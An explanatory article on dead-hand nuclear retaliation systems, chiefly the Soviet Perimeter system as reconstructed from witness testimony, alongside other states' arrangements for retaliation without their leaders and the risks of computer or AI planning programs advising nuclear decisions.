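# Dead-hand nuclear retaliation systems and AI planning for nuclear war

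## Nuclear retaliation, human decision and the two risks of automation

A dead-hand system lets a country's nuclear retaliation go ahead, partly or wholly by machine, without its national leadership. It is meant for use when an attack has killed the people who could order retaliation or cut them off from their forces. The main real example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union brought into service in 1985 and Russia inherited. Separately, computer programs, and lately artificial intelligence (AI), are used to help plan nuclear war. Such a program ranks possible strikes or recommends a course of action, and people choose whether to follow it. Both kinds of system could contribute to a nuclear war that nobody wanted, but in different ways.

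### Why states prepare to strike second

A second strike is nuclear retaliation with the forces that survive an enemy's attack. States want this ability mainly as a deterrent, because an enemy who expects ruinous retaliation has little reason to attack. When two hostile states both have it, the result is mutual assured destruction. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) partly credits this condition for the relative peace between nuclear-armed states in the twentieth century. It quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that the balance is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first.

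Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears an attack. Without it, a government that would much prefer peace may still fire first if it thinks war is coming and doubts that its missiles would survive an enemy first strike. Its enemy can follow the same reasoning and decide to strike sooner.

A decapitation strike is meant to kill or cut off the leaders who could order retaliation, leaving nobody to launch the surviving weapons. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of American launch procedures, estimated that US war plans held more than 900 aim-points in Russia, about 200 of them leadership targets. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), Blair also described America's own command network as acutely vulnerable. The CIA had already examined the concern that Soviet submarines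 might surprise American bombers and command centres with missiles on unusually low, fast paths. In *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), it judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to fly its missiles that way.

A state can respond to the threat of decapitation in several ways. It can make its commanders harder to kill. The United States keeps an airborne command post ready to take off within minutes, and a second type of aircraft can launch land-based missiles if the ground control centres are lost. A state can also use predelegation, which means authorising subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this extensively, according to Blair, and the United States cut the practice back at the end of the Cold War because it weakened civilian control. A third option is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report incoming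 missiles but before any of them lands. In principle, a dead-hand system removes the need for such haste, because retaliation no longer depends on the leaders surviving the attack.

### From sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to decide on, order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. The American system is the best documented. In the United States and France, the president alone can order a launch. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the codes, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, it is unclear whether all three must act.

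Suppose Russia launches missiles at the United States. Within about a minute, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to warning centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. According to a timeline from Global Zero (2020), a disarmament group, the warning teams must rate their confidence that an attack is under way as none, medium or high by the fourth minute. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the work into surveillance, correlation with intelligence, warning and assessment. Automated displays show the event, and staff check it by voice with the sensor sites.

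The procedure calls for two independent sources that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and ground radar, so that a fault in one sensor is not mistaken for an attack. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) estimates that the radars would first detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, and notes that a president under pressure might order a strike before the radar data arrive.

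Meanwhile officers assemble an emergency conference by secure line and bring in the president. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, describes the strike options in the "black book", a short menu of plans that travels with the president in a briefcase. To order one, the president reads out a code that proves his identity. The Pentagon command centre then turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which Knight-Boyle says it can send within a minute. Crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their safes. Land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles can launch after about fifteen, and they cannot be recalled.

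Missile flight time limits how long a country has to detect an attack and decide how to respond. An intercontinental missile from Russia needs about 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine near the coast about 15. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher, subtracts from the 30 minutes two minutes for launching land-based missiles or twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for warning and decision together. The president would have far less of that time: the US Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes, and Blair wrote of six minutes or less, after a briefing that might last only 30 seconds.

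A 15-minute flight leaves less time to decide. If the first assessment comes at minute four, and sending and executing the order takes three minutes, about eight minutes remain to reach the president, brief him and hear his choice. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that a submarine missile on a low path could arrive in about the time it takes to launch a land-based missile, which would leave no time for a decision.

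These figures are not fully independent, because the Global Zero timeline is Blair's own work and Knight-Boyle relies on it for several steps. They also describe the worst case. A war that grew out of a regional conflict might leave leaders hours or days to decide, and submarines at sea can wait for orders long after an attack. The extreme haste comes from keeping missiles in known silos and relying on a fragile command network.

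### What a machine can do in the sequence

Automation can enter this chain at several points, and the word covers very different things.

The mildest form of automation is detection. Infrared satellites, for example, register a launch and pass on the data, and people judge what it means.

A machine can also advise. Nuclear planners already use numerical models to estimate how a given target would respond to a given explosion, and they score a planned strike by its "damage expectancy". The Department of Defense defines this as

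damage expectancy = probability of damage × probability of arrival,

where the probability of arrival is itself a product of three others: that the weapon works, that it survives an enemy strike before launch, and that it gets through the defences. A program that computes such scores and ranks the options by them is a strategic planner in the sense used here, even if it contains nothing that anyone would call AI.

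A more automated system can transfer launch authority to other people. In the best-known accounts of Perimeter, when certain conditions hold, the system gives a small crew in a protected bunker the power to order a launch, which normally belongs to the leadership, but a person still has to act.

In the most automated systems, a machine launches the weapons itself. A familiar example is the doomsday device in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which goes off automatically when its sensors register an attack and which nobody can switch off. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish between supervised autonomy, in which a system acts while a person watches and can step in, and full autonomy, in which it runs for a time with no supervision.

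Most automation in nuclear forces has consisted of fixed if-then rules written by engineers. Such rules work well in predictable settings, which is why autopilots are safe, but badly in situations the engineers did not foresee. This is a problem for a dead-hand system because it would have to work in a country under nuclear attack, and no one can test it in those conditions. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments to be most tempted to accept this risk when they doubt that their second strike would survive without automation. They also expect good uses of automation to reduce accidents and give leaders more time, so automation should be judged by how it is used rather than accepted or rejected as a whole.

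### Two different ways to go wrong

One danger is a false trigger, in which a retaliation system launches, or moves towards launching, when no attack has taken place. This requires a fault in the information the system receives or in how it interprets that information. Satellites may give false warnings of missiles, as Soviet satellites did in 1983, or the system may misread a communications failure as the destruction of the government. Familiar engineering defences include better sensors, requiring more conditions to be met at the same time, and having a person who can refuse.

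The other danger is that a strategic planning program recommends a dangerous plan and people carry it out. This can happen even when every sensor works and every fact in the computer is true. The program might recommend a first strike because it predicts an enemy attack the next day, or a "limited" strike that the enemy then answers with a much larger one. More reliable sensors would not reduce this risk, which depends on the program's goals, its assumptions about the enemy, and how ready its users are to question its recommendations. A bad plan is also harder to recognise as a mistake than a launch triggered by a false alarm, because it can look excellent until the enemy responds.

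Scholars of escalation distinguish between accidental and inadvertent escalation, and the distinction fits these two risks fairly well. Escalation is accidental when a state commits an act it did not intend, for instance through a technical malfunction. It is inadvertent when a state does what it intended but crosses an enemy's red line without knowing it. A false trigger is a case of accidental escalation. Bad advice from a planning program can lead to inadvertent escalation, or to a war that leaders start deliberately because the advice convinced them that they should.

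### How advice can shape a human decision

States usually respond to fears about automation by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that no weapon is used unless a person actively decides to use it. This rules out a machine that fires by itself, but it does much less to limit the influence of a machine that advises, because a person with six minutes and a short list of options may have little left to decide.

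The American launch procedure could steer the president's decision even before any AI was involved. In what Blair called "jamming" the president, officers follow checklists, everyone expects an immediate order to retaliate, and the briefing pushes in that direction. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". The president may reject every option in the black book. Planners can then prepare a small strike fairly quickly, but a large one with new objectives would take too long in a crisis. Whoever writes the options therefore settles much of the outcome in advance. By Blair's account, in some exercises and real missile alerts, none of the other advisers joined the call in time, which left the president alone with the officer presenting the options.

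Defenders of the present arrangements reply that the president can always wait. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that a president would be unlikely to interpret ambiguous data as an all-out attack. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that US policy does allow the president to ride out a first strike. Both sides therefore accept that the president may legally wait, but they disagree about whether a frightened person would do so when the procedure and the advice both favor a prompt launch.

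A planning program could add to that pressure without anyone intending it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile has a 90 per cent chance of working, the same chance of getting through and the same chance of destroying its target if it arrives. Under the damage-expectancy formula, it scores about 0.73 if it is fired before the enemy's warheads land. If it waits in its silo and has an even chance of surviving the attack, it scores about 0.36. A program that ranked options by this score alone would always put early launch above waiting, even though the score does not account for whether the warning is true. Human planners consider much else, but a president who saw only the ranking would be advised to launch early, although the order would still formally be his.

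The two dangers can make each other worse. Dumbacher thinks the key AI risk to nuclear forces is false information entering the intelligence or command system. If a false alarm reaches a planning program, the program bases its advice on it, and a leader may then treat the alarm and the advice as two separate reasons to act, even though both come from the same error. The program could also recommend putting a dead-hand system on alert during a crisis, which would bring that system one step closer to a false trigger.

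The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 requires human involvement in every step that is critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, so the requirement covers advice as well as the decision itself. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, wants AI throughout the warning and communications network and would bar it only from the decision to use the weapons. That decision may be hard to separate from the information behind it when a president has only minutes and one briefer on the phone.

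Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so nobody can count how often a dead-hand system would misfire or an AI planner's advice would lead to disaster. All conclusions rest on indirect evidence: testimony and documents, false alarms that ended harmlessly, theory and calculation, experiments on people, and the behaviour of computer programs in simulated wars.

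## How the Soviet Perimeter system works, from testimony and documents

Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has published a technical description of Perimeter. Most of what outsiders know comes from retired Soviet officers and weapons designers who spoke to American researchers and journalists between 1992 and 2009. Their accounts agree on an outline. A senior official switches the system on in a crisis, sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and equipment checks whether the high command still answers. If nobody answers, command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, take off and broadcast the order to launch. The witnesses disagree about whether a person has to launch the command missiles or whether the equipment can do it alone.

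### Why the Soviet Union built it

Perimeter was meant to let the General Staff, which runs the armed forces, send orders to every missile launcher even after a nuclear attack had destroyed the ordinary channels. Missilery.info, a reference site on Soviet missiles, traces the project to a government decree of 30 August 1974, which gave the work to the Yuzhnoye design bureau. The plan was to put a powerful transmitter on an existing type of missile, as the United States had also done. From high above the Earth, such a transmitter can reach launchers thousands of kilometres apart, even if the cables and masts on the ground have been destroyed.

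Fear of a decapitation strike then made the project more important. America's older submarine missiles were too inaccurate to threaten much besides cities, but the Trident missiles that followed them could hit military targets, and a submarine could fire them from close to the Soviet coast. NATO was also preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote the history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders came to fear decapitation in the late 1970s. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records the same fear among retired Soviet planners interviewed for the Pentagon. Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry, told the interviewers that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.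 His department treated the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night.

Another worry was whether Soviet leaders were fit to make the decision. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, recount a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which officers briefed Leonid Brezhnev on an imagined American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens. When they asked him to push a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Brezhnev had a massive stroke in January 1976 and did little afterwards. His successors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, were ill, and each died within about 15 months of taking office. Hoffman has described Perimeter as a help to such men, because a leader who could not tell whether missiles were really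 coming could hand the decision to somebody else.

None of this explains why the project started, because the decree came five years before the first Trident missiles went to sea, nine years before NATO deployed the Pershings and more than a year before Brezhnev's stroke. These later fears better explain why the Soviet Union finished the system and why its designers considered removing the human decision altogether. A simpler motive may have existed from the beginning. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist who worked on the system, told Hines and colleagues that well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their weapons and communications could survive an American attack and still respond effectively. By his account, this doubt pushed them towards striking first. A command link that could survive an attack would have given them a reason to wait instead.

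### From activation to launch

Soviet designers made it hard for any one person to start a nuclear war through the ordinary system. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book edited by the physicist Pavel Podvig, describes the safeguards. The country's leader, as supreme commander, first issues a "preliminary command", which connects the links through which a launch order would travel. He can give the launch order only after the early-warning system has sent a "missile attack" signal. To launch a first strike, without such a signal, he and the defence minister would both have to order staff to generate one by hand. Perimeter has to let surviving officers bypass these safeguards, but only after a decapitation strike.

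**Activation.** The system is normally off. Thompson's *Wired* article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) describes it as semi-dormant until a high official switches it on in a crisis. His main source was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped build it. General Varfolomei Korobushin, once responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles, also told Hines and colleagues that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

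The sources differ on who can arm the system. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the codes that normally stop lower ranks from launching missiles, so the station can then act without further orders. According to Podvig's book, the supreme commander has to give the authority, probably together with the preliminary command. If Blair was right, the generals could arm the system without the political leadership, and he believed they held every code they needed for an all-out attack. In both accounts, this is the clearest point of human control, because whoever can arm the system can choose not to.

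Once active, the system monitors sensors for signs that nuclear weapons have hit Soviet territory. Accounts differ on what the sensors detect. Korobushin named light, radioactivity and overpressure (the sudden rise in air pressure from a blast). Surikov, whose team designed sensors for the system, named light, radiation and seismic shock. Thompson lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. Combining several kinds of sensor matters more than which kinds are used, because the combination guards against a false trigger. An earthquake shakes the ground but produces no flash or radiation, and a leaking reactor releases radiation but does not shake the ground.

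When Hines and colleagues asked about earthquakes, Korobushin answered, without mentioning this defence, that the system was not on. His answer covers an ordinary day but not the dangerous case, which is an earthquake during a crisis, when the system is active and everyone expects an attack.

The equipment next tests whether its links to the General Staff still work. In the account Yarynich gave Thompson, working links mean that officers who could order retaliation are probably alive, so the system shuts itself down if no further signs of attack appear within perhaps 15 minutes to an hour. If the links are dead, the sequence continues.

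A communications failure alone should not set off the system, because it must also detect nuclear explosions. A small or accidental nuclear strike is a harder case. It could cut the links without killing the government leaders entitled to decide, and both signs the system is designed to detect would then be present.

According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a central or reserve command centre can launch with its own codes if the link to the supreme commander is lost, sensors have registered nuclear explosions, and he has given permission in advance. This differs from Yarynich's version, but the two are consistent if the system has two fallbacks, with the General Staff acting when the leader is dead and the bunker crew acting when the General Staff is dead too.

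**The duty officers.** Authority then passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command. Hoffman describes three officers in a concrete globe deep underground. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, refers to a single man with a launch button, so the size of the crew is uncertain. Warrior Maven quotes a passage from Hoffman's book in which the crew may launch the command missiles if higher authority has given permission in advance, seismic evidence shows nuclear strikes on the ground, and all communications have failed.

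These officers are the last people who can stop the sequence, if they are free to refuse. Hoffman says they would have to decide. Blair's version leaves only a small team to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", which sounds more like an obligation than a choice. Even with full discretion, the officers would have little to base a decision on, because every indicator would suggest that the country had been destroyed and they could not call anyone to check.

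According to Korobushin, the command missiles stand in silos that can withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with more than 100 for Soviet land-based missiles in general. According to Blair, the order travels through a buried low-frequency antenna to launch sites as far as 600 miles away, where the command missiles record the instructions, launch automatically and fly over all the missile fields. They broadcast the launch order and the codes throughout their flight, which Blair put at 30 minutes. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives a range of 20 to 50 minutes.

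Missiles in silos can respond to the broadcast launch order without any action by their crews, so the crews cannot block it by refusing to act. According to Blair, mobile missiles on trucks can also respond without crew action. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the order too, either directly or through relay stations, according to Podvig's book.

### The test of 13 November 1984

The most detailed evidence that the sequence works comes from an exercise that Blair reconstructed. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual about them. By Blair's account, the General Staff had activated Perimeter from a simulated war room in Leningrad by sending the "fail deadly" message to the radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a command missile, a converted SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site. That missile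 flew within radio range of Kazakhstan, where an SS-18 intercontinental missile received the order, left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast.

American sensors recorded both launches, so they are the best-established part of this account. The connection between them is less certain. Blair learned of it from Russians who had designed and operated the system. He wrote that US officials had corroborated key details, but he did not specify which ones.

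If Blair's account is right, the relay worked from end to end, with one missile in flight launching another far away. The exercise is much weaker evidence about how the system would decide to launch, because the General Staff started it deliberately and no nuclear weapon had exploded near Moscow. Someone must have simulated the sensor signals or skipped that step.

A separate series of seven flights between 1979 and 1986 tested the silo-based command missile. Six succeeded fully and one partly. Perimeter entered service in January 1985, before these tests ended. Kataev thought the system was already working in the early 1980s, which may mean that parts of it were ready before the full system was.

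### Whether a person has to give the order

Once someone has activated Perimeter, either the sensors and dead communication links can trigger the launch of the command missiles, or they only give the people in the bunker the power to launch them. Six accounts come from people with direct knowledge or from someone who interviewed them.

| Witness | What he was in a position to know | His account of the final order |
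|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Ran control systems for the Strategic Rocket Forces | Sensors launch the command missiles, and nobody needs to push a button |
| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | Served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 | The idea of an automatic system existed, but the Soviet Union rejected it as dangerous |
| Vitalii Kataev, 1993 | Advised the Central Committee on strategic weapons | People activate the system by hand, and sensors then trigger it |
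| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Designed the sensor trigger with his staff | His superiors approved the trigger, but the chief of the General Staff rejected it |
| Bruce Blair, 1993 | Interviewed Russian designers and operators | A small team carries out mechanical steps, and the rest is automatic |
| Valery Yarynich, 2009 | Helped to build the system | Authority passes to people in a bunker |

Part of the disagreement is about the word "automatic". Blair's article describes a system that needs a human team, although it is the usual source for the claim that Perimeter fires by itself. Much of the automation that alarmed him comes at a later stage, when missiles launch from their silos without their crews. Podvig's book also describes this stage but denies that the command missiles can launch themselves. A writer can therefore call the system automatic or semi-automatic, depending on which stage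 he means.

Korobushin's testimony is harder to reconcile with the rest. His job put him in a position to know, and he told Hines and colleagues in December 1992 that a system "in place" would launch all remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre had been destroyed. Surikov contradicted him nine months later. He told them that he and his staff had designed the trigger, and that the head of his institute and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had both approved it. He said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's own advice, and that it "was never realized".

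One possible explanation is that Korobushin opposed one design and accepted another that Surikov never saw. Another is that he wanted an American visitor to believe that retaliation was certain. He brought the system up while arguing that American plans for limited nuclear strikes "would have been futile", and a deterrent is more useful when the enemy believes in it. Surikov had less reason to mislead, since designers do not usually lie about having their own work rejected. He could be sure what happened to his own trigger, but perhaps not about everything the military built afterwards.

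Danilevich's evidence supports Surikov, and he was close to the decision, having worked directly for Akhromeev from 1984. He told Hines and colleagues that an automatic system could cause an accidental nuclear war, so "this idea was rejected". But his interview is ambiguous. A few minutes earlier he had described a missile that launched after a massive strike, once seismic activity confirmed it, and signaled the remaining weapons to be used automatically. He did not explain whether a person was involved between the seismic detection and the launch. The tape is also unclear where he seems to say that nobody had put the idea into practice.

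The interviews have other weaknesses. Hines and colleagues tried to question witnesses separately to keep them from influencing one another, but Korobushin spoke in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part. Their agreement that the trigger existed is therefore weaker evidence than two separate statements would be. The records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are summaries written from notes, so the wording may be the note-taker's. Hines also described the automatic system to Danilevich before asking him about it, four days after hearing of it from Korobushin.

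Yarynich gives the clearest account of Perimeter as a system under human control, but many later versions depend on him. Thompson interviewed him at length, and he was an important source for Hoffman's book. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* relies mainly on Blair's work and partly on two texts that Yarynich published in 1994. According to its notes, almost no public information exists about Russian nuclear command. Three authors who describe human control therefore do not confirm it independently. Surikov and Danilevich provide better support because they gave their interviews before those works appeared and came from different parts of the Soviet system.

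Opinion has moved towards the view that Perimeter is semi-automatic. The Independent reported in 1993 that other specialists considered Blair's claim unlikely but not impossible. Blair still described an automatic trigger in 2003, but by 2007 he was speaking of "semi-automatic" retaliation. Burr and Savranskaya left the question open in 2009, noting that several of the Soviet officials had described the automatic trigger as deployed. On balance, the evidence favours a system in which people in a bunker launch the command missiles. The evidence for this comes from the designer of the trigger, a General Staff officer close to the decision and a man who helped to build the system. The main evidence for an automatic trigger comes from two officials interviewed together and an article whose author later changed his description.

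### The automatic versions that the Soviet Union rejected

The sources also describe two different designs as the fully automatic version, and these differ in how easily they could have been triggered falsely. In Surikov's design, the command missiles would launch only after the leadership was dead or out of contact and sensors had registered nuclear explosions.

In the design described in Podvig's book, the supreme commander could activate Perimeter after the first warning of an attack, and the command missiles would launch unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. He could cancel retaliation if the warning turned out to be false, and retaliation was guaranteed if he died. But a false warning followed by a broken radio link could have been enough to start a war, because the launch, as the book describes it, did not depend on a nuclear explosion.

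Those who decided on deployment reportedly rejected the timer because nobody might be able to stop the countdown, and by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed Perimeter in that form. Danilevich said it could also do without automatic triggers because missiles had become ready to fire within seconds and better early warning left time to assemble several decision-makers. Korobushin similarly said that, in the ordinary system, an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds, so the leadership could take more than ten minutes to decide and still fire before the first warheads landed. If these officers were right, an automatic launch system would have greatly increased the danger while adding little protection.

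It is unclear from the surviving accounts when the rejection happened. Hines and colleagues, who conducted the interviews, inferred that it came after Akhromeev took charge of the General Staff on 6 September 1984. If so, the automatic trigger may still have been under consideration only months before Perimeter entered service. Surikov is the only named witness for Akhromeev's part in the decision.

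Other well-known details also each depend on one person's account. The timed shutdown comes from Yarynich, as reported by Thompson, and the "fail deadly" message and the Leningrad war room come from Blair, who cites unnamed sources. The figure for the strength of the silos comes from Korobushin. The basic combination of advance activation, sensors and command missiles is much better supported, because witnesses who disagreed about almost everything else described it.

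### What Russia has confirmed since

The Soviet Union's first command missiles for Perimeter were converted SS-17s and SS-20s. By 2001, when Podvig's book appeared in English, Russia was using a version called Perimeter-RTs, with command missiles based on the SS-25. The book describes Perimeter in this period as a reserve communications channel, with missiles that a person launches from the central command centre or a reserve command centre. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that the system was still in place, but on lower alert than during the Cold War.

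The strongest official confirmation came in 2011, when Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter was operational. He was in a position to know, because he commanded the land-based missiles that the system would launch. But he also had reason to say so even if it was false, because the claim strengthens deterrence. His statement does not settle whether the bunker crew has a real choice about launching.

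Claims of recent modernisation have weaker support. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a blog post from November 2018, translates an Interfax report on an interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired general who led the rocket forces' main staff from 1994 to 1996. Yesin said that Perimeter was working and had been improved, but Warrior Maven noted that both claims were unclear. He had also left that post more than twenty years earlier. In the interview, he argued that Russia should consider striking first if the United States placed missiles in Europe. He warned that Perimeter, though designed to survive an attack that kills the leadership, might become ineffective after the American withdrawal from the treaty that had banned such missiles, because their flight times would be shorter.

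Two years later The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Vladimir Putin had told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was. The order was official policy, taken from the Kremlin's account of the meeting, but it concerned the command system in general. The newspaper drew on earlier press reports to add the connection to Perimeter and the claim that Perimeter would trigger missile launches automatically. Readers could easily have taken this old, disputed claim as part of Putin's announcement.

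Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, publicly mentioned the "Dead Hand" in the summer of 2025 while trading threats with Donald Trump. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response to Medvedev's statements. Medvedev revealed nothing about how Perimeter works or who can stop it, and he does not command Russia's nuclear forces.

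## How other nuclear states provide for retaliation without their leaders

Every nuclear-armed state must decide who would order retaliation if its leaders were dead or out of reach. The Soviet Union relied partly on sensors and command missiles. The United States and Britain relied on officers with instructions written in advance, command posts that are hard to destroy, and submarines that can wait to strike back. North Korea has passed a law providing for an "automatic" strike but has not explained what would trigger it.

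### American commanders with advance authority

*NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, a 1956 US paper published online by The President and the Bomb, left the president to decide what authority to use nuclear weapons he would predelegate, or give in advance. Eisenhower began with air defence, approving rules in the mid-1950s for using nuclear weapons against an air attack on the United States, according to Burr (2001), who edited the declassified instructions for the National Security Archive.

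In late 1959 Eisenhower extended predelegation to retaliation. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes instructions that let top commanders respond quickly in specified emergencies. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* identifies the most likely emergency as a nuclear first strike after which immediate communications between the president and defence officials had "become impossible".

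The instructions to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, are more exact. A clause in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* sets two conditions. Procedures approved by the president must confirm that a nuclear attack on the United States has occurred, and the commander must be unable to reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Censors removed the words that follow, so the clause does not show what he could then do. Eisenhower relied on officers to check these conditions. Perimeter's designers later used much the same pair but had sensors and communications equipment check them.

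Other papers show how the government tried to limit the authority. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a draft from February 1957, allowed commanders to use only the size and number of weapons necessary, and only against necessary military targets. It also required them to report any use to the president immediately. The matching instructions for the Atlantic, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required the commander to warn the crews of his "manned retaliatory forces" that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Bombers, unlike missiles, gave him hours to correct a mistake.

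Predelegation works only if a commander with the authority survives, along with some weapons and a way of reaching them. It can also fail if he wrongly believes that the conditions for using that authority have been met. Ordinary radio trouble could satisfy one of them, the loss of contact with superiors. According to a later account by Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a defence analyst, Admiral Harry Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day. Felt had also passed his authority down to subordinates, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii. When contact was lost, the only remaining condition for nuclear use was an officer's judgement that an attack had taken place.

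The presidents knew of the danger. According to the National Security Archive, papers from the Eisenhower and Johnson years show that they accepted "almost automatic" use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. Blair's account of how long the practice lasted is hard to check. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that parts of the practice were still in place, and the White House would not comment.

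### Flying command posts and recorded orders

Advance authority is of little use if the same attack kills the commanders who hold it. From February 1961 to July 1990, Strategic Air Command kept a command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times. A general on board could take over if the headquarters in Nebraska was destroyed. From 1967 the aircraft could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio. A missile would accept the signal only after losing contact with its underground control centre for a set period, and people still had to send the launch order.

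The general's aircraft had to survive, stay within radio range and eventually land somewhere. Constant flight protected it from surprise attack. Since 1990 American command aircraft have spent much more time on the ground, so they depend more on early warning to escape an attack.

The Emergency Rocket Communications System was designed to send launch orders even if radio stations were lost. From the 1960s until 1991, the United States kept a few command missiles of its own, which in later years were converted Minuteman IIs in Missouri. Once an authorised person had issued a launch order, a crew would record it in the missile's transmitter and fire the missile. The missile would then broadcast the recording for up to about half an hour, and bomber, missile and submarine crews who received it would check the codes and carry out the order.

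Unlike Perimeter, the American system had no sensors that could start the sequence, and it broadcast to crews rather than directly to missiles in silos. If everyone with the authority to issue an order had died, the missiles that carried the broadcast would have had nothing to transmit, a weakness that Perimeter was built to remove. An attack could also have destroyed those missiles in their silos before anyone used them.

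### Sealed letters and submarines that can wait

Each new British prime minister decides in advance how the country's missile submarines should respond if an attack kills both the prime minister and the deputy chosen to make nuclear decisions. The prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine, and the navy locks each letter in a safe on board. The government does not publish the options, but the usual accounts list four: retaliate, do not retaliate, let the submarine's commander decide, or put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

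Before opening the safe, the commander must establish that the British state has stopped functioning. He listens for naval signals from headquarters and makes other checks, the full list of which is secret. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air, and that silence would have to last for some days. A British crew can then fire without a code from London, although it takes several people acting together.

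This arrangement is vulnerable because it needs one submarine to survive, and Britain normally has only one on patrol. The commander could also mistake a long communications failure for the country's destruction, though days of listening make that less likely. The prime minister wrote the letter without knowing who would attack or why, and a commander under orders to retaliate might not know whom to hit.

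The United States, Britain and France all keep missile submarines on patrol continuously. A submarine at sea is very hard to find, so its crew can wait to fire until someone has worked out what happened. States with such submarines therefore have less need for launch on warning or for a machine that decides quickly.

Submarines still need somebody to give the order. American crews cannot open the safe that holds a launch key without a combination that arrives with the order, so a submarine that nobody can reach cannot retaliate. To reach its submarines, the navy keeps aircraft that trail very long antenna wires and send low-frequency signals through the water. ChinaTalk's list of future uses of AI includes one that could make the oceans transparent, so that submarines would be easier to detect. Their commanders could then no longer count on being able to wait.

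### What "automatically" means in North Korea's law

North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. Under the official English version, if an attack by hostile forces places the nuclear command and control system "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" (Smith, 2022, *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*). Under the same clause, the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance" (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

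On paper, this threshold is far lower than Perimeter's, because the clause requires only that the command system be in danger, even from a non-nuclear attack. In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Ankit Panda, a specialist on North Korea's nuclear forces, interpreted the message to be that Kim Jong Un's enemies would face retaliation even if they killed him or cut him off, including by cyberattack.

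Panda told Smith that, for the time being, he expected the threat to be carried out through organisational steps rather than by a machine. For instance, a senior party official might confirm that Kim had died in the conflict, and that confirmation would release the weapons. On this view, "automatically" describes a standing order under which officers have no formal choice but must still act.

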